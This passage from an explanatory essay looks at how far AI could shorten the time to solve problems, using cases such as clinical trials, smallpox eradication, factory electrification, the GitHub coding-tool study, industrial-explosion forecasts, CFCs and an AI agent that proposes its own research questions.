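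Trials are much harder to shorten for osteoporosis, which weakens the bones. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* reports that the final trials of osteoporosis drugs typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years, and cost $500 million to $1 billion. Even people with weak bones rarely break one in any given month, so researchers have to wait for enough fractures.

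Adding participants shortens the wait for events, but it doesn't make the treatment act sooner. By the formula above, a trial of 12,000 people over four years amounts to 48,000 person-years, which 576,000 people would provide in a month. They might well have enough fractures between them. However, the drug needs time to strengthen bone, so after one month people taking it would break bones about as often as everyone else, and the drug would wrongly appear useless.

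Researchers can sometimes shorten a trial by measuring an earlier sign, known as a surrogate endpoint, instead of waiting for the outcome itself. For example, bone density changes before the number of fractures does. But the sign may mislead. In a trial published in 1990, fluoride increased the density of patients' spines by about 35 percent, yet it didn't significantly reduce spinal fractures, and it increased fractures elsewhere. Researchers can safely rely on a surrogate only after long trials have shown that it predicts what patients care about, and even then it may fail for a drug that works differently.

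### A treatment for one infant

In February 2025, about six months after a baby named KJ Muldoon was diagnosed with a rare inherited disorder, doctors in Philadelphia gave him the first dose of a gene-editing treatment designed for him alone. The disorder stopped his liver from clearing ammonia, which can damage the brain or kill. A team led by Rebecca Ahrens-Nicklas and Kiran Musunuru designed the treatment to correct one wrong letter in his DNA.

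In those six months the team designed the editor, tried it on cells and on mice that carried KJ's mutation, and tested its safety in monkeys. The US regulator took one week to approve its use. By May, after three doses, KJ could eat more protein and needed half as much of one of his medicines.

Getting from KJ's diagnosis to his treatment took about half as long as getting from the virus's genetic sequence to an authorised Moderna vaccine, mainly because the treatment skipped large trials. The doctors knew exactly what caused the disease, and a gene editor can target that kind of cause directly. They could see within weeks whether the treatment was helping. KJ was also in great danger without it, so it was reasonable to accept unknown risks. A vaccine for hundreds of millions of healthy people has to meet a much higher safety standard.

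With one patient and no comparison group, doctors could not measure precisely how much the treatment helped, and they will have to follow him for years to look for late side effects. The case still shows how quickly medicine can respond to a well-understood problem, but most common diseases, including heart disease and Alzheimer's, have no single faulty DNA letter to correct.

### Could trials take one year?

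In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicts that powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. He lists five things that could limit this progress: the slow pace of the physical world, missing data, problems that are complex in themselves, restrictions people impose, and the laws of physics. He still expects a tenfold acceleration, mainly because a few discoveries, such as CRISPR gene editing, drive much of the progress in biology. The same researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests to him that talent is scarcer than data. Scientists had also known about CRISPR in bacteria for about 25 years before anyone made it into an editing tool.

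The whole field could speed up tenfold even if some individual problems were still slow to solve. One five-year trial fits into a decade along with the work that leads up to it, but two in sequence would fill the decade and leave no time to invent the treatment. The forecast is therefore most plausible for diseases whose treatments show their effects within weeks or months.

Amodei later went further in an interview. After Dwarkesh Patel remarked that most clinical trials fail because the drug doesn't work, Amodei speculated that trials will become much faster as AI designs better drugs, and might take one year. Asimov Press replies that he confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Only about 10 percent of drugs that enter clinical trials succeed, and AI might raise that figure, but researchers testing an excellent drug still have to recruit patients, satisfy regulators and wait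 for the outcome.

Asimov Press again uses osteoporosis as its main example. Rats whose ovaries have been removed lose bone much as women do after menopause, and tests on them predict unusually well which drugs will work. Almost 84 percent of final-stage osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with about 58 percent for all diseases. Even so, the trials are so long and expensive that only two drug candidates remain in late-stage development.

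The reply is right about trials that wait for slow outcomes, but it treats success and speed as too separate. A higher success rate shortens the search for a treatment, even if no trial becomes shorter. If a company tested one drug at a time and each attempt took six years, a 10 percent success rate would mean ten attempts on average, or 60 years. A 50 percent success rate would reduce that average to two attempts, or 12 years.

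Trials of drugs with stronger effects also need less data. By a standard approximation, an event-driven trial that compares a drug with a placebo needs about 840 events to detect the drug's effect if it prevents a fifth of events, but only about 90 if it prevents half. With the same number of participants, the trial of the stronger drug would take about an eighth as long. In his essay, Amodei similarly attributes much of the slowness of trials to drugs with weak or ambiguous effects.

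Safety limits how far trials can be shortened. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one person in 10,000, researchers have to treat about 30,000 people, however well the drug works. A one-year trial also can't detect a side effect that takes five years to develop. Trials that short are realistic for a strong drug against a fast-moving disease. For most chronic diseases, they would also require surrogate endpoints that researchers have good reason to trust.

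Asimov Press adds that AI needs data that is slow to collect. Drug-design systems are trained mostly on data from cells and animals, which predict human biology imperfectly. Small early trials in people would provide more useful training data, so running many more of them might be one of the best ways to shorten later trials.

### The trial record of AI-designed drugs

As of October 2026, no drug that AI discovered or designed had full approval from the US regulator, according to *AI drug discovery FDA approvals* (2026), a report by IntuitionLabs, which sells AI services to the drug industry. This is partly because developing a drug takes about ten years. Santoro (2026) describes 2026 as the first year in which a meaningful group of AI-designed drugs reaches Phase III, the large final trials. The lack of approvals is therefore weak evidence that the drugs don't work, but better evidence that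 designing drugs faster has not yet made new medicines available sooner.

The results so far are mixed. Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025) reports that Recursion announced a mid-stage trial of a drug for a disorder of the brain's blood vessels in September 2024. The drug was safe, but there was little evidence that it helped. IntuitionLabs describes a success in June 2026, when Takeda's psoriasis drug zasocitinib beat an approved rival in a Phase III trial. It is disputed whether this counts as a success for AI, because the drug came out of physics-based computer modelling that began around 2016 and acts on a target other researchers had already validated.

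*Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, a 2026 review in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*, is critical of the field as a whole. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) reports that the reviewers call AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited". AI has become good at identifying drug candidates, but these run into the same difficulty as other drugs in Phase II, where researchers first look for good evidence that a drug helps patients. Some of the reviewers suggest a reason in an article in Timmerman Report. Scientists know more than a million molecules that bind to a biological target but only thousands of marketed drugs, so AI has far more examples of binding to learn from than of successful treatment.

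Rentosertib has gone further in development than any other drug whose target and molecule both came from AI. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used one AI system to choose the target, a protein called TNIK, and another to design a molecule that blocks it. Hebenstreit and colleagues report that going from discovery to a candidate ready for preclinical development took 18 months instead of the usual five or six years.

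Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* gives the results of the first test of whether the AI-discovered drug helps patients, a 12-week trial in which 71 patients received either a placebo or one of several doses. The amount of air patients could breathe out after a full breath rose by an average of 98 millilitres in those on the highest daily dose and fell by 20 millilitres in those on the placebo. The difference is promising but far from conclusive, because there were so few patients in each group.

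Insilico gave the drug to the first patient in its Phase III trial in September 2026. The trial is due to enrol 320 patients at 47 hospitals and clinics in China and treat each of them for 52 weeks. Its main measure is how much lung capacity patients lose in a year, so a faster computer can't shorten the treatment period. In a statement from Insilico Medicine (2026), the trial's lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start of Phase III if all goes well. If AI had found the target and designed the molecule in an afternoon, patients might have had the drug about 18 months sooner, but they would still have had to wait for the trials.

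## How long does it take to put a known solution into use?

After a drug passes its trials, a manufacturer still has to make it, doctors have to prescribe it and patients have to take it. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) discussed this stage of putting solutions into use in a September 1998 debate about Vinge's singularity on the Extropians' mailing list. Hal Finney, a programmer, thought that computers might multiply humanity's problem-solving ability thousands or billions of times. He expected new ideas to leave the laboratories "far faster than they can be incorporated into society as a whole". He also expected some people to push ahead while others held back, and called the resulting strain "social shear".

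Robin Hanson replied that economic growth had long worked this way. He said people had always had far more ideas than they could implement, and the rate at which they could absorb change had long been one of the limits on growth. If he is right, having many more ideas would mostly give people more to choose from. Solutions would come into use sooner only if the extra ideas were better, or if some of them helped speed up implementation.

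### From the first vaccine to the end of smallpox

In May 1796 the English doctor Edward Jenner infected an eight-year-old boy with cowpox, a mild disease, and later found that the boy was immune to smallpox. The World Health Assembly declared smallpox eradicated in May 1980, 184 years later. The table divides those years into rough periods according to what was still missing.

| Period | Years | What was still missing |
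|---|---|---|
| 1796 to about 1951 | 155 | A vaccine that survived tropical heat and that laboratories could make in bulk |
| About 1951 to 1959 | 8 | An international decision to attempt eradication |
| 1959 to 1967 | 8 | Enough money and staff |
| 1967 to 1977 | 10 | The work of finding cases and vaccinating people around them |
| 1977 to 1980 | 3 | Confirmation that no cases remained |

Ignorance and manufacturing problems account for most of the first period. Early doctors kept the vaccine alive by passing it from one person's arm to the next, which sometimes also spread syphilis. When Spain sent the vaccine to its American colonies in 1803, the ship carried 22 orphan boys, and doctors vaccinated a few at a time so that one would still have a fresh sore on arrival. Around 1950, Leslie Collier in London developed a reliable way to freeze-dry the vaccine, so it no longer had to be passed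 from person to person.

Politics and money were the main obstacles after that. The World Health Organization set out to eradicate smallpox in 1959, but its members gave the programme little money until 1967. The campaign that followed cost about $300 million, which governments could easily have afforded eight years earlier. Its workers also learned to stop outbreaks by searching for cases and vaccinating the people around each one, instead of vaccinating a whole country.

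The periods overlap more than the table shows. North America and most of Europe had eliminated smallpox by the early 1950s, mostly with older vaccines, because they had refrigerators, doctors and working health departments, so wealth could partly make up for a worse vaccine. For a well-off Londoner, who could get vaccinated by 1800, the solution was in use within four years.

A far cleverer scientist might have made the first 155 years much shorter, though freeze-drying also needs good vacuum pumps and refrigeration. The next 16 years depended mostly on governments agreeing and paying.

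### Four sources of delay

Proven solutions take time to put into use mainly because things must be built and supplied, approval and legal requirements must be met, organisations must change, and people must be willing to adopt something new. Each of these causes of delay has a different remedy.

**Construction and supply.** According to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, factories in China usually take 10 to 12 months to build and can take as little as 6 to 9. In most Western countries they take two years or more. Tesla's factory in Shanghai produced its first trial cars eight months after construction began. Factories everywhere use similar machines, so much of the extra time in the West probably comes from things other than the physical work. Converting an existing American car plant takes only 6 to 10 months. Companies can also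 save time by keeping spare capacity or by building before they know whether a product works, as vaccine makers did in 2020.

**Approval and law.** AI could help a regulator read applications faster, which would shorten the queue, but collecting evidence from trials would take as long as before. When an old law forbids the solution or assumes that a human is in charge, a legislature has to change that law. Opponents can slow that process no matter how good the solution is.

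A known solution may bring little benefit until organisations change how they work. Electric power reached factories in the 1880s, but labour productivity didn't grow much faster until the 1920s. Reis's *We're in 1905* retells the economic historian Paul David's explanation. Factory owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept everything else, including the tall buildings in which a central shaft drove all the machines through belts. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. Reis quotes trend growth in productivity (output per unit of input) of 1.5 percent a year from 1899 to 1914 and 5.1 percent from 1919 to 1929.

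With better advice, owners in 1890 might have known how to lay out an electric factory. But switching would still have meant abandoning buildings with decades of use left, so many would sensibly have waited for the old ones to wear out. New firms often adopt a solution faster because they have nothing to abandon.

**Willingness to adopt.** England made smallpox vaccination compulsory for infants in 1853. Tens of thousands of people protested against the law in Leicester in 1885, and from 1898 parents could refuse on grounds of conscience. The state provided the vaccine free, but many parents didn't want it. A good record, a free trial or the example of neighbours can persuade people, but each takes time.

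All four delays are short when the means of delivery already exist and nobody has to change how they work. A phone company can send a security fix to hundreds of millions of phones within days. That speed depends on years of earlier work on networks and update systems, and on owners who have agreed to automatic updates.

### More code, but few more releases

Software needs no factory and usually no regulator, so it shows how much delay remains without them. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It combined public records of their work with Microsoft's internal data on who used which AI tools between 2022 and 2026.

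The economists compared three kinds of AI coding tool. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. A synchronous agent edits and runs code while the developer watches, and an asynchronous agent works alone on a task until it finishes. The economists matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similar developer from the same calendar week one year earlier, then compared what happened next. The two had to have been about equally active over the previous 12 weeks. The economists used developers from a year earlier because many people who seem not to use AI now may be using it privately.

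The table gives the estimated combined effect of adopting all three kinds of tool. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a release is a version packaged for people to use.

| Measure | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
| Commits | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.3x |

Commits rose by 180 percent, but releases rose by only 30 percent. A developer who used to release something every 13 weeks would now do so every 10. The release figure measures throughput, because the study didn't track how long individual requests took from the day a user made them to the day the change was available.

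Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which every stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort, such as reviewing and deciding what to include. How far extra code can stand in for effort depends on a number called the elasticity of substitution. At zero, extra code is useless without matching extra effort, and at higher values it can replace more of the effort. They estimate 0.25, which is low. If the output of one stage rises by a factor of A and human effort at the next stage stays the same, the model gives

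gain at the next stage = [θ/A³ + (1 − θ)]^(−1/3)

where θ is roughly the percentage by which the next stage's output rises for each 1 percent rise in what it receives. If θ is one half, for example, twice as much code raises the next stage's output by 21 percent, ten times as much raises it by 26 percent, and unlimited code still raises it by only 26 percent. This is the weak-link argument from economic growth, applied inside a single project. Developers can loosen the limit by moving the time they save on coding into reviewing, which the formula leaves out.

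More releases also don't necessarily lead to more use. The economists looked at new applications in four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. Since mid-2025, the number of new applications had risen in most of the marketplaces, sharply in Apple's. But total use of new applications in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, had not risen in any of the four. A growing share of new applications failed to find even a modest audience. The additional applications may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them, and the data can't yet separate the two explanations.

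These results come from observing people who chose to adopt AI, not from a randomised experiment. Placebo tests with ordinary programming tools and comparisons with earlier field experiments make the results more credible. The study leaves out most software that companies write for their own use. The gap between release and use may be much smaller for that software, because the intended user often requested it.

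*Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026), a dataset page, gives a lower estimate of the effect on output. The researchers trained a program to recognise AI-written functions in more than 30 million commits by 160,000 developers. They estimated that AI wrote 29 percent of Python functions in the United States, but that this had raised quarterly code contributions by only 3.6 percent. Their estimate reflects how far AI use had spread at the time, while Demirer and colleagues measured the effect on those who adopt each tool, so both can be roughly right.

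### How many firms use AI?

The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of American firms about AI every two weeks. In September 2023, about 4 percent said they had used it in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. By autumn 2025, the share was about 10 percent. In November 2025, the Bureau began asking about AI in any business function, including work such as marketing and bookkeeping, and the share jumped to about 18 percent. Because the question changed, this jump doesn't show that adoption nearly doubled within weeks.

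On the new question, the share of firms using AI rose from about 18 to about 22 percent in eight months. If it kept rising by half a percentage point a month, it would reach 80 percent in nearly ten years. But new technologies usually spread along an S-curve, and if the odds that a firm uses AI kept growing at the same rate, the share would reach 80 percent in about seven years. Both estimates extrapolate years ahead from a short and noisy record.

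The survey also counts a firm that uses AI to draft one advertisement the same way as a firm that has rebuilt its whole business around AI. Factories made limited use of electricity decades before they reorganized around it.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think AI will follow a similar course to electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, restate an argument they had published that April. They divide the path from an AI method to its effects on society into four stages:

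1. Researchers develop a new capability.
2. Companies turn it into a product that works reliably enough to sell.
3. Early users find out what it is good for and how to avoid its faults.
4. Organisations, industries and sometimes laws adapt to it.

Each stage has its own limits on speed. In a talk reported by the technology publisher O'Reilly, Narayanan said the last stage takes the longest. He and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, even if its capabilities keep improving quickly. They don't think self-improving AI would change this, because a better design can't remove obstacles outside the AI system. For example, air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the high cost of not modernising it is obvious.

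They also distinguish deployment from diffusion. A company deploys a model by making it available, which can take a day. The model diffuses only as people use it for more of their work. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users used one on any given day. About 12 percent of American doctors said in 2024 that they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent the year before. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, *AI as Normal Technology*, report that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but that they used it in only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours.

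The ChatGPT example partly weakens their argument. Use of thinking models had barely changed in a year, but by their own account it rose dramatically after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The rise was almost immediate because GPT-5 automatically selects when to use thinking, so users no longer had to choose. AI companies can presumably remove other such obstacles, though changing how a hospital works is much harder than changing a menu in an app.

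Narayanan and Kapoor describe their thesis as almost a tautology, since few people deny that benefits arrive only when someone uses a technology. But the four stages alone don't tell us how long each will take. The estimate of decades comes from earlier technologies. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but objects to inferring from this that AI resembles past technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

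### What could make implementation much faster?

Competition can force organisations to change sooner than they would like. A company that keeps its old methods may lose customers to one that doesn't, and countries can face similar pressure. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, makes this argument about robots in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026). If one American state bans productive robots, he argues, the factories will go to another state, and if only one country allows them, it will soon have a far larger industrial base than the others. But AI can also intensify competition without producing anything useful. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this in the law, where both sides in a dispute can write more documents and neither gains.

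Money and permissions come faster than usual in emergencies. Denain and Rivière compared how fast production grew before and after several sudden rises in demand.

| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after |
|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25x | 2.8x |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32x | 1.91x |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1x | 4.65x |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1x | 1.7x |

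These are very fast increases by industrial standards. But even with government funding and wartime urgency, the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing. An emergency can remove most of the delay caused by approvals and reluctance, but building and equipping factories still takes time.

Robots that build robots might shorten that part too. Today, doubling the number of factories would be of little use because there wouldn't be enough workers for them. If AI could do all the work that people do, including operating machines, a factory could make its own workers. Binder used official tables of what each of 402 American industries bought from the others in 2017 to calculate how fast such an economy could grow. If the economy used that year's production methods and put everything it made into further growth, output would double about once a year.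 With construction delays included, output would double in less than two years. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months.

The start would be slower because hardly any of the robots exist. Binder expects total production to take several years to double after AI that can do human work arrives. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in the next two. Raising everyone in the world to the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or between three and four doublings. He argues that if some tasks still need people, workers freed from other tasks can do them. With one task in 20 left to people, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. This assumes that those workers can learn the remaining tasks and are willing to do them.

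In the podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Forethought researchers Davidson and MacAskill consider still faster growth. They describe an "industrial explosion" in which AI first directs human workers, then robots and factories reproduce without human labour, and finally machines build things atom by atom. They also discuss a case for output that eventually doubles every week, and the limits that natural resources would set. Rapid self-copying is physically possible, since duckweed can double in a few days. But duckweed grows from water, air and dissolved minerals, and nobody knows how to make a machine that does anything similar. The estimate of a year is much better supported than the estimate of a week because it is based on factories that exist.

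Denain and Rivière are more cautious about the first few years. They estimate that manufacturers produced about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. If robots become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027 and demand for them becomes nearly unlimited, they consider a rate of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. The tightest limit is the supply of precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Today's entire output of suitable reducers would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year.

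Ten million robots would equal about 0.3 percent of the world's workers, or perhaps 1 percent if each robot worked three shifts. The forecast assumes that ordinary people run the expansion and leaves out robots that build other robots, so it fits the early years of Binder's scenario better than the later ones.

Driverless taxis are an early example of this kind of delay. One participant in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* says that Waymo's self-driving technology now works, but that the company will need years to expand before most taxis are driverless.

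### Evidence that would separate the two views

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with the people behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid AI progress. The *AI 2027* side expects AI to transform the world radically within a decade, with progress speeding up once AI automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual improvement from year to year.

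Better models are weak evidence for either view, because both sides expect models to improve. Narayanan and Kapoor said they were puzzled when people moved towards their view out of disappointment with GPT-5. Slow adoption so far is also weak evidence against an industrial explosion, because Binder's argument concerns AI that can do a person's whole job, and he says current systems are far from that.

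The main disagreement is over what happens after such systems exist. Binder thinks AI workers will spread as skilled new employees do, since a firm can hire an experienced accountant without rebuilding its offices. If AI workers are more like electric motors, most of their value will come only after firms reorganise around them. To tell which is right, researchers would have to record when AI first becomes able to do a job, then measure how long it is before AI does most of the hours worked in that job. A gap of 15 years in many occupations would count heavily against Binder, and a gap of one or two years would count heavily against Narayanan and Kapoor. They plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents, into a system that detects when agents cross capability thresholds of this kind.

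Software can give an earlier indication of whether the human bottleneck is easing. In the data from Demirer and colleagues, autocomplete raised commits by 36 percent and releases by 10 percent, so the rise in releases was 28 percent as large as the rise in commits. With all three kinds of tool, it was 17 percent as large. Releases grew more with the newer tools, but the later stages held back a larger share of the gain. If that share shrinks with the next generation of tools, and people also use more of the software, the bottleneck will have begun to ease.

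For the physical economy, construction times are more informative than the number of robots, because people still buy many of today's humanoids for research or publicity. If robots built and equipped a Western factory in three months, that would be strong evidence that implementation times can shrink. If factories still take two years to build after capable robots are common, permits or supplies are probably causing the delay.

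### Delay as a choice

People sometimes wait deliberately, to find out what a technology does before they depend on it. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma. While a technology is new, people can easily change it, but they can't see its harms. By the time the harms are clear, so many people and businesses depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

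In September 1960 an American company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide, which was already popular in West Germany. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application for the US regulator, repeatedly asked for more evidence of safety. Fourteen months after the application, doctors in other countries linked the drug to severe malformations in newborn babies. More than 10,000 children were affected worldwide, but very few in the United States, where only people given trial supplies had taken it. The delay protected Americans because people elsewhere had used the drug first and the harm had had time to appear, but it would not have benefited them if the drug had been safe.

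Testing the waterworks' new filter in a few towns first is worth the delay if a serious defect is likely enough. Suppose 100 towns need the filter, and each year without it does $1 million of harm in each town. The filter may have a hidden defect that appears only after three years and would cost $50 million a town to fix. If the chance of a defect is p, installing the filter everywhere at once has an expected cost of $5 billion × p. Trying it in five towns first has an expected cost of $250 million × p, plus $285 million in harm to the other 95 towns over the three-year wait. The trial is better if p is above 6 percent. A system that could reliably predict such defects might bring p below that, and the towns would then have good reason to install the filter at once.

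In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that published *AI 2027*, proposed a much longer deliberate delay. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it wants to postpone superintelligence until 2040 so that the world is ready for it. The plan is to slow research, require more openness from AI companies, and spread power among more companies and countries. Binder's point about competition applies here too, since each participant could gain by abandoning the joint delay early.

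Collingridge wanted people to introduce technologies in small steps, keep them flexible and learn quickly from mistakes while they are still cheap to correct, rather than simply wait until a technology had proved safe. In the filter example, if the towns choose a design that costs only $10 million to replace, the trial is worthwhile only when the chance of a defect is above 30 percent. Below that, they can install the filter everywhere at once and correct it later if they have to.

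## Who identifies the problems, and how long does that take?

A town that tries out a filter before relying on it at least suspects that the filter could have a hidden defect. Many problems do harm for decades because nobody suspects they exist. The time to solution starts when someone identifies the problem, so it excludes those decades.

### CFCs and the ozone layer

In 1928 a team of General Motors chemists led by Thomas Midgley was looking for a safer refrigerant. Refrigerators then used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison people when they leaked. The team chose chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which don't burn and are barely toxic. Sales began around 1930, and manufacturers later used CFCs in spray cans and foam.

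In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in *Nature* that CFCs drift up unchanged into the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light breaks them apart there, and the chlorine they release destroys ozone, which protects people from the radiation that causes skin cancer. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and later agreed to ban them. The ban took effect in the last countries in 2010. According to a 2022 United Nations assessment, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

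| Period | Dates | Years |
|---|---|---|
| First sales to the warning | 1930 to 1974 | 44 |
| Warning to the treaty | 1974 to 1987 | 13 |
| Treaty to the worldwide ban | 1987 to 2010 | 23 |
| Ban to expected recovery over Antarctica | 2010 to 2066 | 56 |

If the solution was in use once the ban covered every country, the time to solution was 36 years, less than the 44 years it took to identify the problem. Replacing CFCs everywhere on the day of the warning would have eliminated those 36 years but not the 44 before them. CFCs did little damage in the early years because production stayed small until after the Second World War. But the most common CFC in refrigerators lasts about a century in the atmosphere, so part of what leaked out in 1950 is still there.

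Lack of thought explains only some of the 44 years. Molina took up the question in the autumn of 1973, and he and Rowland worked out the main argument within about three months. They relied on James Lovelock's recent measurements of CFCs over the Atlantic, made with a detector he had invented in 1957. His figures suggested that, for one CFC, nearly all that had ever been released was still in the air. A cleverer chemist might have asked ten or fifteen years earlier where the gases went, but somebody would still have had to measure them.

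The worst damage to the ozone layer went unnoticed for longer. British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low ozone values, but its software had flagged them as probable errors.

In software, people can take far longer to notice a problem than to fix it. A flaw called Shellshock entered the widely used program Bash in 1989. Stéphane Chazelas found it in September 2014, and a first, incomplete fix was available 12 days later. AI can shorten such delays. The systems in DARPA's contest found even flaws that nobody had planted, because a crash clearly shows that something is wrong, whereas no fault in a refrigerator showed that CFCs damage the ozone layer.

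### Stating the problem

Noticing that something is wrong is often only the first step in identifying a problem. In 1973 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, distinguished well-structured problems from ill-structured ones. A problem is well structured if, among other things, a machine could apply a definite test to a proposed solution, and the solver can describe the starting point, the goal and the permitted steps. Finding a larger network for the degree–diameter table is a well-structured problem, but designing a house is ill-structured because the clients can't list everything they want in advance. They may realize they want a quiet study only when they see a plan without one.

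Simon thought the boundary was vague. An architect breaks the design of a house into smaller, better-structured problems while working on it, and Simon argued that much of the effort of problem-solving goes into this structuring. Faster thinking should shorten that work too. But if he was right, somebody has already done much of the work on any problem that comes with a precise test, as do most of the problems that AI has solved fastest.

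Also in 1973, the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber described "wicked" problems, meaning tricky rather than evil. One of their examples is poverty. Someone who defines it as a lack of income already has money in mind as the solution, while someone who defines it as a lack of skills has education in mind. People also disagree about what would count as solving poverty, so there is no agreed point at which to stop. Every serious attempt changes people's lives, so planners can't try several policies and then undo the ones that fail.

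The ozone problem was easier in this respect. Companies and governments argued for years about the evidence and the cost, but hardly anyone disputed that a thinner ozone layer would be bad, or that measuring ozone would show whether the layer was recovering.

### When people want different things

Suppose the waterworks can choose among three filters. Filter A removes 90 percent of the contaminant and adds $20 a year to each household's bill. Filter B removes 99 percent and adds $90. Filter C removes 85 percent and adds $40. A computer can rule out C immediately, because A is cheaper and removes more. It can also estimate how many more illnesses B would prevent than A. But whether preventing them is worth another $70 a year per household depends on what the residents value, and a parent with a new baby may disagree with a pensioner who can barely pay the bill.

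Perfect knowledge of everyone's preferences may not settle the matter either. Suppose the town must choose among three sites for a new treatment plant. A third of the residents rank them north, east, south, another third rank them east, south, north, and the rest rank them south, north, east. Two-thirds then prefer north to east, two-thirds east to south, and two-thirds south to north. Whichever site the town chooses, a majority would prefer another, so no calculation can find a majority winner.

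Faster reasoning can still help when a disagreement about aims is partly about facts. It can also produce an option that lets the losing side give up less. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, opposed limits for years but began to support international ones in 1986, when it thought it could develop substitutes. With substitutes, protecting the ozone layer no longer meant giving up refrigerators.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) similarly argues that an AI could find good questions by looking for contradictions between publications or for measurements that theories predict badly. It could also estimate how much an answer would reduce uncertainty, but it can't decide on its own which human needs should come first.

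### The novelty bottleneck

If people have to supply the aims, their own speed may limit everything else. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, turns this idea into a simple model. A task consists of E decisions. The AI can guess what the person wants for most of them, but for a share ν (the Greek letter nu) it can't, and the person has to say. The person also spends some effort per decision on checking the AI's work, correcting it and dividing up the task. If c stands for these three costs together,

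human effort = (ν + c) × E.

With 1,000 decisions, a tenth of them new (ν = 0.1), and c equal to 0.05, the person does 150 units of work. A project twice as large takes 300. A better AI lowers ν and c, but as long as either is above zero, doubling the project still doubles the human effort. The effort stops growing only if the AI can handle the whole task.

Liang admits that this proportionality follows almost directly from the assumptions. If the AI learned during the task, for instance, fewer and fewer decisions would be new to it, and human effort would grow much more slowly than the project.

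The paper then applies Amdahl's law to science. If 90 percent of scientific work is routine and 10 percent is a chain of insights that each depend on the previous one, then making the routine part instant speeds up science about 10x. Liang points out that this matches Amodei's forecast for biology. The match is weak evidence, because the 10 percent is an illustration and nobody has measured it. The maximum speedup would be 20x if the share were 5 percent, and 5x if it were 20 percent.

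The 10x ceiling applies when people come up with the new insights at human speed. Liang concedes that an AI thinking 100 times faster than a person could fit a year of such work into a few days. The model explicitly excludes AI systems that set their own goals, and whether the ceiling lasts depends largely on how well such systems can come up with insights.

### AI systems that propose their own questions

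In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026), a human set the research area in one or two sentences and an AI agent did the rest. The agent worked roughly as follows:

1. It listed at least six recent technologies and what each had made possible.
2. It looked for fields in which people had been unable to judge something for lack of that ability, and wrote at least twelve questions.
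3. It dropped or revised questions with known faults, such as an answer that follows from the definitions.
4. It asked a different AI model to criticise the best five, then chose one and carried out the study.

In five consecutive runs, the AI agent produced 77 candidate questions and five finished papers without scientific advice from people. It had 12 hours for each draft. Other AI models rated the papers at or near the modest standard of a conference workshop, but human experts have not yet confirmed those ratings.

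This is a counterexample to the idea that human effort must grow with the task, since the human wrote the same sentence or two however long the study was. But those sentences mattered a great deal. During development, when the instructions set the field as computer science, one run produced 15 candidates, 7 of them about compression, storage and similar matters, the kinds of limits that the instructions had placed on the agent itself. After Fujimura added a sentence suggesting societal problems, 14 of 15 candidates were about such problems, and the agent chose to study the monitoring of contaminants in drinking water. Other parts of the instructions also changed between the two runs, so the added sentence may not explain the whole difference.

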